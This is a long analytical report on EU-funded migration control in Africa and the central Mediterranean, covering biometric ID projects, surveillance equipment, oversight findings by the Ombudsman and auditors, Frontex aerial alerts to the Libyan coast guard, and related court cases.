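The trust fund set aside 60 million euros to help Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire modernise their civil registers and create national biometric identity databases, according to Euronews' *European funds for African IDs*. Such databases automate the matching of fingerprints or faces. Civipol, which ran much of the work, said the aim in Côte d'Ivoire was to identify genuine Ivorians and organise their return more easily. European officials told Euronews that the projects were not designed for deportation, and a Commission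 spokesperson said that no European body had access to the databases. The spokesperson's statement is compatible with Civipol's, because European police do not need access if the Ivorian authorities will search the database and confirm that a person is a citizen.

In 2023 the European Commission issued a broader denial, claiming to a reporter whose investigation the European Press Prize has published that the fund had never paid for a biometric civil register. But the Senegalese project's official title, which the Commission quotes in a letter to the EU's ombudsman, includes the creation of a national biometric identity file. An internal presentation that the reporter obtained suggests that the biometric part has since been dropped. Senegal's data protection authority was legally required to approve the project, but heard of it only after the government had approved it. There is no documented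 case of anyone using the planned database against a person, probably because the biometric part never went into service.

The same letter shows how long it takes to find out about such a project. In December 2022 a member of the public asked the Commission for the Senegalese documents. Officials identified 33 and withheld 13 entirely, mainly to protect commercial interests. The applicant asked for a review in May 2023 and received a final decision in September 2024, more than 21 months after the first request. The Commission then released parts of several more documents, leaving out passages to protect Civipol's methods.

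Since 2018, EU money has helped to build at least nine border posts in Senegal and four regional branches of a police division against migrant smuggling, equipped with fingerprint and facial recognition software, drones, servers and night-vision goggles. But the Commission says that Senegal created the branches and that the EU only pays for equipment and training. Facial recognition is the clearest example of AI among these tools. Another system, MIDAS, can automatically query Interpol's watchlists, which need not involve AI.

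In February 2023 two members of the European Parliament, Cornelia Ernst and Tineke Strik, visited the border post at Rosso, on the river between Senegal and Mauritania. The station chief showed them a device from the Israeli company Cellebrite that copies call logs, photos, locations and WhatsApp messages from a phone. Border police use it on West Africans they suspect of trying to reach Europe. Nothing published about the Rosso device shows that it does more than copy data, so officers choose which phones to search and read the contents themselves. Someone crossing into Mauritania has not tried to enter Europe, so the police are looking for evidence that the person intends to.

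Amnesty International's researcher Ousmane Diallo told the reporter that nothing prevents the police from turning such tools on civil society or politicians. The evidence that this has happened is uneven. A former Spanish intelligence agent told *El Confidencial* in 2022 that authorities in several African countries used technology from Spain against opponents and activists, and that Madrid knew. That claim rests on one unnamed source. There is better evidence that a police unit was used this way than that any device was. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, recounts an Al Jazeera report from February 2024 that Senegal's government had used a special unit to put down protests violently. A 74-million-euro trust fund project had created, trained and equipped the unit to fight cross-border crime near Mali.

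The auditors visited a similar force in Mauritania and judged it a success within the country. It had evacuated people from floods, intercepted weapons and drugs, and helped to catch convicted terrorists who had escaped from prison. A unit with these abilities could also break up demonstrations if the government in power ordered it to.

According to the organisations that complained to the ombudsman, the fund supplied Niger with surveillance drones, cameras, software, a wiretapping centre and an IMSI catcher, a device that imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their location. The complainants stressed that the equipment arrived during a crackdown on activists. The timing is a good reason to worry, but it does not show that the police tracked any particular activist, and nothing in the complaint suggests that software chose the targets. The army overthrew Niger's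 government in July 2023, and any equipment still working came under the control of rulers whom no project document had assessed.

### Coastal surveillance in Tunisia and Libya

Tunisia has waited years for its coastal surveillance system. In 2020 the Commission added 10 million euros to a border project so that Tunisia could monitor its entire coastline. The project's implementer cancelled the tender in 2023 after realising that the work would not be finished before the fund closed. The remaining 5 million euros went on other equipment. In May 2026 the Commission expected a new tender within months. Suppliers have yet to meet the specifications that will determine whether the system detects boats automatically.

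Tunisia has a rescue coordination centre in Tunis with seven sub-centres, three under the navy and four under the National Guard. The EU is also paying for a radio system at 28 points on the coast and for nine patrol boats, most of which have arrived. Frontex and the member states can alert these centres to a boat just as they alert Libya.

The Commission amended the project document for some of this support to take account of member states' comments on human rights. However, the new version no longer referred to a rights-based approach or to helping border police recognise trafficking and other abuses at crossing points. Officials did not have to tell the committee, because the fund's rules did not treat changes to human rights safeguards as significant, as they did budget increases of more than a fifth.

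In May 2024 a group of international media outlets reported that authorities in Morocco, Mauritania and Tunisia were rounding up Black people, some of them legal residents, and leaving them in the desert. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the journalists used tenders and images to match vehicles from the round-ups to ones European countries had supplied. This is the best-documented misuse of European equipment in the region. A court could trace a vehicle the same way, from a tender to a number plate or photograph. It would be much harder to show that a fingerprint match or a copied phone had led to an expulsion, because these leave nothing for a bystander to film.

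In Libya the new equipment goes to land borders as well as the sea. An earlier issue of Statewatch's *Outsourcing Borders* (2026) draws on a report by the EU's border assistance mission there on the six months to February 2026. The mission had agreed to supply drones, night-vision binoculars and vehicles for the western border, and was planning a maritime distress radio network that would eventually cover 385 kilometres of coast. It was also discussing training in open-source intelligence and cyber investigations with General Haftar's side. The mission complained of its own "limited ability" to monitor how it carried out projects and spent its budget. None of the equipment it listed is described as using AI.

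According to a German diplomatic cable from March 2026, Greece's delegation told other member states that it had deployed 83 agents in search and rescue operations with Libya. Statewatch, which obtained the cable, has asked the Greek authorities what this means, and Greece's maritime minister said in April that Libya would use its own coast guard. The deployment may matter more in law than the drones, because if Greek officers were taking part in interceptions, passengers could argue, as the applicants in *Hirsi* did, that a European state had control over them.

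### The Ombudsman's decision of 2022

In October 2021 six organisations, including Sea-Watch, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies but cannot order them to act. They objected that the Commission had handed over surveillance technology without first assessing its effect on human rights. Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries* says they wanted a finding of maladministration.

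The result was the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, which Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, signed on 28 November 2022. Her staff reviewed 20 projects across the fund's three regions. They found that only three of the action documents identified a concrete risk to human rights and measures to reduce it. One of these risks was the possible misuse of data that the project would collect. In the other documents, the section on risks covered logistics and the project's chances of success, although one mentioned human rights risks and proposed to mitigate them by "assessing human rights risks".

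The Commission argued that neither the EU's financial rules nor the trust fund guidelines required an assessment before a project started, and that its template said only that an action document "may include" one. It said that national governments in the partner countries were mainly responsible for respecting human rights, and that it could suspend funding if they did not. It had earlier told one of the complainants that it could not make a partner country adopt EU-standard data protection law before supplying the software for a database, and that the fund had no mandate to monitor how the country used the tools after a project ended.

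The Commission had a point about attribution. If Niger's police misuse a wiretapping centre, that is Niger's act. But O'Reilly was asking whether the Commission had informed itself properly before it paid, and she relied on the EU's treaties and on the duty of diligence that applies to any administration. She also doubted the value of the power to suspend funding, because it works only after the harm and seemed to be unavailable for transfers of technology or skills. That seems right, since a government still knows what is in a database after the Commission stops paying for it.

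She also criticised the procedure. The committee could have as few as five working days to read an action document, and under internal guidance a single session of the expert review should be enough. Her team found no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the partner countries. The fund's public risk register did not cover human rights risks as such.

Even so, the outcome was mild. O'Reilly found "shortcomings", closed the case and suggested that future trust fund projects should include a separate human rights assessment. The Africa fund had stopped signing contracts for operations eleven months earlier, so the suggestion came too late for the projects that had prompted the complaint. The decision gave nobody in Niger or Senegal a right to compensation or an explanation.

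The Commission may not have accepted this point at once. In 2023 a spokesperson told the reporter in Senegal that the EU assessed the human rights impact of all its security projects, before and during them. When Tineke Strik asked for the assessments that year, three Commission departments said they did not have them. One added that no regulation required them, according to the European Press Prize investigation.

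### The auditors' report and what followed

The auditors looked at what officials wrote before a project started, as the Ombudsman had, and also at what happened afterwards, in 16 projects and five countries. Five of the projects' action documents concerned border or security work in very unstable places, and two of these mentioned no risk to human rights. Of the 58 reports the auditors read by EU staff on visits to projects, only one recorded a check on whether the project was doing harm.

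The action document for the Libyan border programme promised that Italian police would monitor the use of the equipment and that Libyan officials would be chosen under strict criteria. The auditors saw too little evidence of either since the project began in 2018. When they asked about human rights training, they received one 30-minute presentation on drafting rescue procedures, which six senior Libyan officials had attended in Rome in March 2023. The Libyan authorities refused to let the auditors enter any of the detention centres that the fund had improved. The Commission's monitors reported that the work had made living conditions slightly better but had not changed how guards treated detainees.

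Those monitors were an innovation. From September 2020 a consultancy sent the Commission monthly reports on human rights in Libya, 27 by December 2022. But nobody had set up a process for acting on them, and there was a nine-month gap before the next contract. Allegations from other sources were handled no better. Ten programme officers told the auditors in a confidential survey that they had reported alleged abuses to colleagues, but headquarters had a record of only one allegation.

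Commission officials described to the auditors situations in which they would suspend certain activities in Libya. The auditors found clear indications that one of these situations had occurred, but the Commission had not suspended any activities. It explained that support had to continue to preserve life and relieve migrants' suffering.

External reviewers checked 130 projects and reported no human rights problem in 121 of them, which favours the Commission. But this is weaker evidence than it first appears, because several consultants told the reporter in Senegal that they had little time to look for unintended effects, and one said that positive findings seemed to be expected.

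In its replies, also titled *The EU trust fund for Africa* (2024), the European Commission said the implementing partners were responsible for protecting human rights. Two years earlier it had told the Ombudsman that the main responsibility lay with partner governments. Both can have duties, but someone detained in Tripoli would turn to the Italian interior ministry under the first answer and to the Libyan state under the second. They would not turn to the Commission under either answer, although it approved the project and manages the fund.

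The monthly reports may matter for complicity, because under a knowledge test an institution that commissions regular reports on abuse in Libya can hardly claim not to know about it. A claimant would still have to show that a particular boat or bus contributed significantly to a particular detention, and the auditors found that some Commission staff did not know where the fund's activities in Libya were taking place.

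The Commission accepted every recommendation. By the end of 2025 it was to assess human rights risks systematically, write down a procedure for handling allegations and record why it continued or suspended support. The member states' governments expressed concern about the lack of a formal procedure in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 17/2024* (2024) and urged the Commission to develop a robust one. They also commended efforts to prevent irregular migration.

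A similar argument had meanwhile arisen over Tunisia, with which the Commission signed a memorandum in July 2023. O'Reilly's second decision, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission intends to guarantee respect for human rights* (2024), concerned that agreement. The Commission had insisted that a non-binding memorandum needed no prior assessment. Her inquiry found that it had assessed risks, including those to human rights, before signing, but had not told the public or mentioned this in its first reply to her. She asked it to publish a summary of that assessment, set criteria for suspending contracts and encourage its partners to let individuals complain. Of these reforms, a complaint mechanism would do the most for a person harmed by a funded force, but the Ombudsman could only suggest it.

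Secrecy remains a problem in 2026. The public version of the Libya file describes efforts to improve detention, but Statewatch found that the passages the Council blacked out were more explicit about the abuse of migrants, "severe conditions" in the centres and a crackdown on organisations that help migrants. Governments therefore discussed these facts in the same file as the new border programme, which weakens any later claim that they did not know.

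### Lives saved and fewer crossings

The Commission argues that its cooperation with Libya saves lives at sea, relieves migrants' suffering and breaks the smugglers' business. It adds that suspending assistance would be unlikely to improve the situation. Italy's government defends the memorandum as a way to fight traffickers and curb crossings.

The auditors found that departures from Libya and arrivals in Italy were still much lower than in 2016. Except in 2019 and 2020, Libyan forces returned more people each year than they had in 2016. But the share of departing migrants whom they returned began to decline in 2019, and the number reaching Europe by the central Mediterranean rose steadily from that year on. The auditors concluded that there was not enough data to connect these trends with the fund's support. None of the three border projects in their sample had an indicator for the number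 of people rescued or intercepted.

The fund's first boat reached the coast guard in 2023, so the EU cannot credit it with the fall in departures from Libya before then. Italy's boats and money, which came earlier, are a more plausible cause, as are the deals and conflicts among Libya's armed groups. The Commission has suggested measuring the impact of border work by counting arrivals in Italy, but that count would also fall if people took another route or stayed in detention. *Europe's Libya deal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, makes the same objection. In Niger, the EU helped to draft a law that made most travel in the north illegal. Crossings fell on particular routes, but all the routes became more dangerous and smugglers raised their prices.

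Fewer people attempting the crossing very likely means fewer drownings on that route. This is the strongest part of the case for EU support, and critics do not always give it enough weight. But it does not show that Libyan forces make a given crossing safer. The Commission's own monitors reported that the coastal authorities did not always respond to emergencies and sometimes conducted operations in ways that might break international law. A full count of deaths would also have to include people who die in Libyan detention or in the desert after a return, whom drowning figures leave out.

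The claim about smugglers is even weaker. In 2017 Bija, the coast guard commander whom the UN later sanctioned for trafficking, travelled to Italy to meet officials about border control. The auditors warned that some of the money for detention centres might have reached criminal organisations through subcontractors.

Whether suspension would make things worse depends on what the EU suspends. Withdrawing blankets, medical care and evacuation flights would hurt detainees who have no other source of help. Patrol boats, and buses that carry people from the port to a detention centre, don't provide this kind of direct help, and the auditors thought the fund's support might have made these transfers easier and the overcrowding worse. The Commission could keep the first kind of aid and stop the second, but it has defended both with the same argument about saving lives.

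## Since 2017: aircraft, drones and software replace ships

Libyan patrol crews can only stop the migrants they find, and the central Mediterranean is large. Since 2017, European aircraft have found many of the migrant boats there. European ships that could take people on board used to operate in the same waters, but governments have withdrawn most of them, so the aircraft now report boats that others must reach.

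### How the ships left

In October 2013, after a shipwreck near Lampedusa killed more than 360 people, the Italian navy began a rescue operation called Mare Nostrum that took its ships close to the Libyan coast. It ended after a year, and Frontex then ran a smaller operation. In 2015 the EU sent warships against the smugglers in Operation Sophia. Like all captains, those on the mission had to help people in distress, and they took the people they rescued to Italy. By 2019 Italy would no longer accept this. That March the member states kept the mission but suspended its naval patrols, and told it to rely on aircraft and keep training the Libyan coast guard.

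Operation Irini, which replaced Sophia in 2020, has ships, but governments can move them out of an area if they conclude the ships encourage departures. Frontex also pulled back its operation off the Italian coast, from 70 nautical miles to 24.

Il Post's *Nel Mediterraneo ormai i migranti si respingono con i droni* (2025) dates the use of drones and military aircraft in these waters to 2017. By April 2025 there were about ten, some of which flew every day from Sicily, its smaller islands or Malta. Frontex operates many of them, mostly through private companies, and its Heron drone began flying from Malta in May 2021. A newer model, the Heron 2, takes off from Crete to watch the 350 kilometres of sea between the island and Libya, according to Newsday (2026). *Frontex spends half a billion on aerial surveillance* (2024) indicates the cost in its title.

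Frontex has practical reasons to prefer aircraft. The Super King Air, the small plane it uses most visibly, cruises at more than 500 kilometres an hour, while the Italian coast guard's best-equipped rescue boats can do about 70. Someone inside Frontex told Il Post that the agency also relies on aircraft because it has too few ships. It has no real fleet and borrows ships and crews from national coast guards.

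*Frontex in the Central Mediterranean*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives two accounts of the change. In the official one, Europe is helping Libya build a rescue service like Italy's or Malta's and fills the gap from the air in the meantime. In the other, which independent experts and aid groups support, the rescue service is a fiction that lets Frontex and Italy direct Libyan interceptions and deny doing so. Governments had the ships to continue Sophia's patrols but chose to withdraw them. That decision shows only that they no longer wanted to land people in Italy, not that they commanded a Libyan force.

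The shift from ships to aircraft matters legally, whatever its motive. In *Hirsi*, Italy had jurisdiction because its sailors had the migrants on board. An aircraft crew takes nobody on board, and whoever receives its message decides where the migrants end up.

### From a sighting to a message

Frontex can report a boat through two channels, and they reach different people.

Frontex notifies the rescue coordination centres of the coastal states concerned, which in the central Mediterranean are Italy, Malta, Tunisia and Libya (Monroy, 2026, *Sea-Watch recovers drowned people in the Mediterranean and criticises EU*). Civilian rescue organisations are not on the distribution lists. They hear of a boat from Frontex only if the pilot also makes a distress call on VHF channel 16, which every ship in the area can receive. According to Monroy, pilots do this when they consider a boat unseaworthy,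 but Frontex told Human Rights Watch that it calls all ships only when there is a risk of imminent loss of life.

These calls are rare. Frontex told Human Rights Watch that it made 21 in the central Mediterranean between January 2020 and April 2022, and that its aircraft detected boats there 433 times in 2021. Even if all 21 calls had been made in 2021, they would have covered fewer than one in twenty of that year's detections.

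The EU's 2014 regulation on sea surveillance in Frontex operations sets out a broader view of distress. It requires crews to consider factors such as whether a boat is seaworthy, how many people it carries for its size, and whether it has enough fuel, water and food to reach shore. An overcrowded rubber boat off Libya would probably fail all these tests. Human Rights Watch argues that Frontex's practice conflicts with the regulation, and says the UN's human rights and refugee offices share the broader view.

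Even a call on channel 16 may be of limited use. The German newspaper *nd* and Sea-Watch found several calls in which the Frontex crew left out the boat's course and speed. The crew of Sea-Watch's aircraft asked for this information more than once and did not get it. In those cases the Libyan coast guard reached the people first.

It is less clear how a boat's position reaches the Libyan coast guard. According to an investigation by the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, as summarised by the news site Libya Update, Frontex sends the coordinates to the region's rescue centres, which notify the coast guard. But on 26 September 2026 Sea-Watch's reconnaissance plane picked up a radio transmission from Falcon01, an Italian drone flying for Frontex. In the recording, Monroy reports, the pilot confirms having passed the position of an inflatable boat to the Libyan coast guard. A Libyan patrol boat then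 took the roughly 65 people on the inflatable back to Libya.

The two accounts may describe the same thing. In western Libya the coast guard runs the rescue centre, so the body that Frontex alerts as a coordinator is also the one that sends the patrol boat. A message to Tripoli therefore leaves little doubt about which ship will go, unlike one to a rescue centre in Rome.

Mcneil (2026) reports in *EU officials meet to strengthen border agency as activists sue* that on 1 October 2026, the day EU ministers met in Luxembourg to discuss border surveillance, activists presented new evidence of Frontex passing data to the Libyan coast guard.

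In July 2022 Frontex's interim director, Aija Kalnaja, answered questions from Özlem Demirel, a German member of the Left group in the European Parliament, about how the agency recognises an emergency. Demirel had also asked whether Frontex knew that Malta's armed forces apparently let overloaded and unseaworthy boats sail through their rescue region without acting. Statewatch, which published the answer, describes it in *Frontex* as a cursory outline. The question about Malta is important because if one of the responsible rescue centres tends not to respond, a message sent to all of them will in practice reach whichever one does.

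### Eurosur

Frontex and the member states also share information through Eurosur, a network set up in December 2013. Each participating country has a national coordination centre that gathers reports from its border police, coast guard and sometimes its navy, and enters some of them in the network. Frontex adds what its aircraft, satellites and analysts find and combines everything into a "European situational picture", essentially a shared map with layers for incidents, patrol positions and analysis. Frontex also grades each stretch of the external border by the seriousness of what is happening there, so that governments know where to send more officers.

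Eurosur is a border surveillance system and does not replace the alerts sent to rescue centres. Libya does not take part in it, and a boat's coordinates reach Tripoli in a separate message. The Commission's plan to extend Eurosur to third countries could change that.

The EU's rules on Eurosur forbid giving a third country information that it could use to identify people or groups at serious risk of torture or other violations of their fundamental rights. This ban should cover a boat's position, because a patrol crew can use the position to seize those people without knowing their names, and the ban would achieve very little if it covered passenger lists but not coordinates. Frontex could argue that a position identifies nobody because it contains no names, and a court might prefer that narrower reading.

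### What the software does

Much of the equipment in these operations, such as cameras, radar and thermal sensors, is not AI. It collects images and signals that people can interpret without help from software. The sensors on the Heron 2 in Crete can detect activity below a ship's deck, according to Newsday, but this does not show whether people or software interpret the data.

The clearest cases of automation are Eurosur's vessel detection, behaviour alerts and location prediction. Roughly, vessel detection software searches a satellite image for shapes or radar echoes that look like ships and compares them with the identity and position signals that most large ships broadcast, so a vessel without a matching signal stands out. Behaviour alerts use ships' tracks over time to pick out, for example, a ship that leaves its usual route or stops where ships don't normally stop. Location prediction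 uses a ship's known course and speed to estimate where it will be.

These services are probably better at finding a trawler than a small wooden boat. Migrants' boats rarely broadcast a signal, so there is usually no track to analyse, and a low boat made of wood or rubber reflects radar poorly. Published descriptions don't include error rates, so it is hard to say how much the services contribute to interceptions off Libya.

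The best official overview gives little detail. It is a discussion paper, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence in Migration, Asylum and Border Management* (2026), which the Council presidency sent to national officials in March 2026. It describes national projects "at different stages of maturity". Some governments use AI to study migration trends in large datasets. Others are testing tools that check identity documents, look for risk indicators in migration data or arrange case files for officials. The paper names no system that detects boats. It mentions AI for search and rescue, action against smuggling and "situational awareness" at the borders only as developments expected under an EU strategy.

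The presidency also insists that humans must always make the decisions in an asylum procedure, but it makes no similar promise about alerts at sea. Anyone a Libyan crew takes back never reaches an asylum procedure, so the alert may be the last European decision about them.

Jones and Lanneau (2025), in *Automating Authority*, a Statewatch report on AI in European policing, found that Frontex was deploying new surveillance technology and building systems to collect and analyse data. They say the report contains no "smoking guns". Its most detailed findings about automated selection concern a different group, visitors who do not need a visa and will have to apply online for a travel authorisation. A Frontex unit is to use statistics on attributes such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence and occupation to produce risk indicators that will be used to flag some applicants as risky.

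Jones and Lanneau also show that plans can go well beyond current practice. In a 2022 study for Frontex and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's migration databases, consultants proposed software that would learn what normal applicants look like and mark anyone who deviated as "suspicious". They wrote that the system should not predict the future, yet included a component called "Produce Predictions". The study was a research document, and the consultants stated that its outcome did not mean anyone would use AI in this way.

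| Task | Who or what performs it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Filming boats from aircraft and drones | Cameras and other sensors, with people watching in Warsaw | In use; no published evidence of automated detection in the video |
| Finding vessels, flagging odd movements, predicting positions | Eurosur software | Among Eurosur's services, according to Yang and colleagues |
| Grading sections of the border by seriousness | Frontex, working with member states | In use |
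| Choosing whom to alert about a boat | Officers in Warsaw | In use |
| Studying migration trends, checking documents, sorting case files | National AI projects | Some in use, many on trial |
| AI for search and rescue and against smuggling | To be decided | Planned in an EU strategy |
| Flagging visa-free travellers as risky | Statistical indicators from a unit at Frontex | Under construction in 2025 |

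The most important open question is whether software picks out boats in the drones' video before a person sees them. If it does, officers in Warsaw can consider only the boats it selects.

### The flight tracks of 2021 and 2022

Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics had to study this system largely from the outside. They sent Frontex 30 requests for documents. After handling 27 of them, the agency had identified thousands of relevant documents and released 86, many with large parts blacked out. It also refused to let them visit the situation centre or interview its operational staff.

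Investigators could also track the aircraft that Frontex charters, because most planes broadcast their position and enthusiasts on the ground collect the signals. There is no public list of these aircraft, so Border Forensics compiled one from call signs and transponder codes, with help from Sea-Watch's air crews and several journalists. It then bought the recorded tracks of those aircraft from May 2020 to September 2022 from ADS-B Exchange, a tracking platform that does not hide any aircraft at the owner's request. There are few receivers near the sea off the Libyan coast, so the tracks have gaps, but they still show that each aircraft had its own area and flew regular search patterns there.

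On 30 July 2021 the Heron drone first broke its flight pattern at 05:20 GMT, turning sharply west and flying a loop, probably because it had detected the small wooden boat with about 20 men. The Sea-Watch 3 was then 30 nautical miles to the south, where its crew was rescuing 40 people from another boat, some of them with severe fuel burns, according to Human Rights Watch. Alarm Phone, a volunteer hotline for people in distress at sea, had alerted the crew to that boat. No free rescue ship was near the wooden boat, and at ten knots the Sea-Watch 3 would have needed about three hours to reach it. Its crew came across the interception by chance, but with a distress call at 05:20 they would have known where to go.

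A passenger on another boat, carrying about 80 people, described hearing a drone overhead that morning. Some hours later, according to Il Post, another drone stayed above them for about five minutes and circled once or twice. The Libyans arrived two hours after that. This sequence fits well with Frontex having alerted the Libyans, but the passengers would have seen the same thing if a patrol had already been on its way.

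The study's statistical analysis covers 2021 and 2022. Border Forensics combined figures from the UN's migration and refugee agencies, the Maltese government, Frontex's incident database and a classified EU report, though these sources did not always agree. It found a moderate to strong correlation between Frontex's flying hours and Libyan interceptions, but none between flying hours and the death rate. It also estimated that Frontex's information had led to almost a third of the 32,400 captures at sea in 2021, or roughly 10,000 people.

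The correlation is the weaker of the two results on interceptions. Calm weather brings more departures, and planners who expect departures have a reason to send more aircraft. Flights and interceptions would then rise together even if the flights made no difference. The estimate of a third is better evidence because it is based on links between particular sightings and interceptions, but any errors in Frontex's database would affect it.

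The result on deaths needs as much caution. Nobody records a boat that sinks unseen, so an aircraft may add to the known deaths by finding wreckage or bodies. Aerial surveillance could therefore save some lives without lowering the recorded death rate. But this analysis does not support Frontex's claim that its flights save lives.

Newer figures from Frontex's follow-up reply to Demirel, reported by Monroy, complicate the study's broader conclusion that the system serves interception and not rescue. In 2021, the year the study covered, Libyan patrol boats picked up the passengers in almost half of about 450 sightings. From 2022 to 2024 the share was between 16 and 23 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a system that exists only to support interceptions.

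The share of sighted boats that Libyan forces stopped has since risen again, to around a third of 704 sightings in 2025. Faster deliveries of EU-funded boats to the two Libyan forces after 2023 may be part of the reason. Frontex notified the centre in Tripoli 484 times in 2025, almost twice as often as the year before. If all the boats that Libyan forces stopped were among those 484, nearly half of the notifications ended in an interception.

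By 10 August 2026 Frontex had notified Tripoli of 158 sightings, a slower pace than in 2025, and Libyan forces had intercepted the boats in 106 of those cases, or two thirds. Monroy's article also describes the 106 interceptions as almost half of all cases, which would make sense if Frontex had sighted well over 200 boats and told Tripoli about only some of them. Either way, a notification to Tripoli now seems more likely than not to end with the passengers back in Libya. An officer who sends one can hardly regard that outcome as a remote possibility, which is relevant to whether the officer has the knowledge that complicity requires.

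### The Irini spreadsheet

Fayol and Harari obtained internal files from Operation Irini that cover a longer period than the 2022 study. The main document is a list of "migration incidents" from July 2019 to October 2024, begun by a French and an Italian officer. Each entry gives a GPS position and indicates who detected the boat first. The percentages below are calculated from Fayol and Harari's counts.

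| Entries on the list | Incidents | People |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,969 | 350,628 |
| Libyan forces picked people up | 1,053 (15% of all) | 61,118 (17%) |
| Libyan forces, after a first detection by Frontex | 452 (43% of Libyan cases) | 23,499 (38%) |
| Rescue organisations picked people up | 763 (11% of all) | 45,421 (13%) |

Italian ships carried out more than half of the operations. The Libyan share grew over the five years, mostly because the rescue organisations' share fell.

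The list almost certainly misses many Libyan interceptions. Libyan forces captured 32,400 people at sea in 2021 and had returned more than 20,700 in 2022 by November. Together, those figures nearly equal Irini's total of 61,118 for more than five years. Because European officers keep the list, it is also more likely to include boats that European aircraft reported, so Frontex's share of all Libyan interceptions may be lower than 43 per cent. Border Forensics' lower estimate for 2021, almost a third of the people intercepted, supports this. The figure of 452 boats is more reliable than the percentage, since missing entries could only add to it.

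A first detection does not prove that the interception depended on it. The column records who saw the boat first, not who told the Libyan crew. Frontex may have alerted only Rome or Valletta, while the Libyans found the boat on an ordinary patrol or heard of it from another source, such as Alarm Phone, which passes the positions of boats that call it to the relevant rescue centres. The 452 also leave out boats first reported by others, such as a fishing crew, even if a drone then followed them and relayed their positions, and the Libyans might never have caught them without it.

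To establish whether an alert led to the interception of a particular boat, an investigator would need the time and recipient of each message and the Libyan vessel's track before and after it. A patrol boat that changed course ten minutes after an alert would be strong evidence. Frontex has the messages, but the Libyan vessels' tracks are much harder to obtain. *Der Spiegel* concluded that the Libyan authorities could not have located the boats on their own. This supports the view that they generally depended on European information, but does not prove it for any one of the 452 boats.

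The law on complicity requires somewhat less, because the help need not be essential. Sharing a boat's position could be enough if it brought a Libyan crew there sooner, even if the crew might eventually have found the boat anyway.

At least 54 Libyan interventions took place outside Libya's search and rescue region. They are only about 5 per cent of the Libyan total, but they are the most awkward for Europe because another state had the coordinating role there. Fayol and Harari used GPS data to check the positions and found that several boats Frontex had listed at the edge of the Tunisian and Libyan regions were outside both. Frontex says it alerts the responsible rescue centre, which it can do only if it knows which region a boat is in.

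### Frontex's duty to alert

Frontex has a serious defence in its argument that maritime law obliges it to alert the coastal authorities. By late September 2026 more than 1,970 people had died or gone missing in the Mediterranean that year, and an officer who withheld a boat's position from the only authority with a vessel nearby might be leaving people to drown. Frontex also did not create Libya's search and rescue region, and it can fairly say that it has no power to decide who coordinates rescues there.

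Critics reply that a rescue ends only when people reach a place of safety, and that Libya isn't one. The EU's institutions do not really dispute this. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) points out that the Commission acknowledges it cannot guarantee migrants' safety there. MSF was protesting against a further 25 million euros for border management, rescue and anti-smuggling work in eastern Libya. The EU had signed the funding agreement in mid-October 2026, according to a letter from the Commission's president.

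The 2014 regulation strengthens the critics' case. It forbids crews in Frontex operations to land people in a country where they face a serious risk of torture, or to hand them over to its authorities. A ship coordinated by Frontex could not lawfully carry the 20 men to Tripoli. Frontex would answer that an aircraft hands over information, not people, and the wording may support it. On that reading, though, the regulation oddly forbids one way of getting people to Tripoli while allowing another that is just as reliable.

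Frontex notifies Libya about many boats that it does not consider close enough to disaster to require a call to every ship. The distinction is defensible, since rescue law recognises several degrees of emergency. But if a boat is not about to sink, there is time to look for a ship that would take its passengers to Europe. If it is about to sink, Frontex's own rule requires a call that rescue organisations can hear. The duty to save life therefore does not explain, in either case, why Libya's coast guard should be told about a boat and a civilian rescue ship should not.

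In the remaining cases, where a Libyan vessel really is the only one within reach, the duty to alert ought to prevail, because people have to be alive to benefit from any other right. How often this happens depends partly on Europe's choices. Human Rights Watch wants Frontex and the member states to put ships where they fly aircraft, to call all nearby vessels whenever a boat is overcrowded or unseaworthy, and to keep aircraft at the scene to document what happens. Keeping aircraft at the scene would cost the least, because they are already there, and the video would show whether a Libyan crew had carried out a rescue or a capture.

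Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer, whose job is to raise such objections, monitors the agency's operations and advises its executive director, who does not have to follow the advice. The Consultative Forum, a panel of international bodies and civil society groups that also advises Frontex, thinks the director should follow the officer's advice more closely. In its report on 2025, the forum asks for operational plans to contain specific thresholds and measures to reduce risk as a condition for the agency's support, according to World Border Congress' *Frontex Consultative Forum publishes its 13th annual report*. For the flights off Libya, a threshold might be that officers notify Tripoli only after establishing that no other vessel can arrive in time. An officer who sent an alert without checking would then be breaking a written rule rather than exercising judgement.

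Agence Europe's *Frontex Consultative Forum on Fundamental Rights points to major shortcomings* reports that some operational plans still lack the necessary safeguards. The Forum also regrets that Frontex's management board blocked a reform of the complaints procedure that would have let the fundamental rights officer send complaints about national border guards straight to the competent authorities. Passengers whom a Libyan crew has taken back to Libya can in principle complain about the people in Warsaw who sent the alert, but they would first have to learn that an alert was sent.

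## Since 2018: victims go to court

Frontex's complaints procedure lacks the safeguards of a court, so people who want a binding ruling have to sue. They can sue states at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and Frontex at the EU courts in Luxembourg, where the General Court hears the claim first and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law only. Neither Strasbourg nor Luxembourg has yet awarded anything to a person whom Libyan forces took back. Strasbourg has closed a case of this kind without examining the harm, but the Court of Justice has ordered two claims against Frontex to be reconsidered.

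### The shipwreck of 6 November 2017

During the night of 5 to 6 November 2017, about 150 people left Libya in a rubber dinghy. The rescue coordination centre in Rome received a distress call from the boat, 33 nautical miles north of Tripoli. Rome asked all nearby ships to help and the Libyan centre to take charge of the rescue.

The Sea-Watch 3 offered to direct operations at the scene, but the Libyan centre gave that role to the *Ras Jadir*, the patrol boat that would catch the wooden boat in July 2021. Völkerrechtsblog's *The End of ‘Contactless Control’ or the Time to Overcome Jurisdictional Constraints* (2025) summarises the survivors' account of what followed. The *Ras Jadir* came so close that its swell left people drowning. Its crew handed out no life jackets, beat survivors with ropes and threatened them with weapons. A French warship, an Italian navy helicopter and an aircraft of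 the EU's naval mission were also there but took no part in the rescue.

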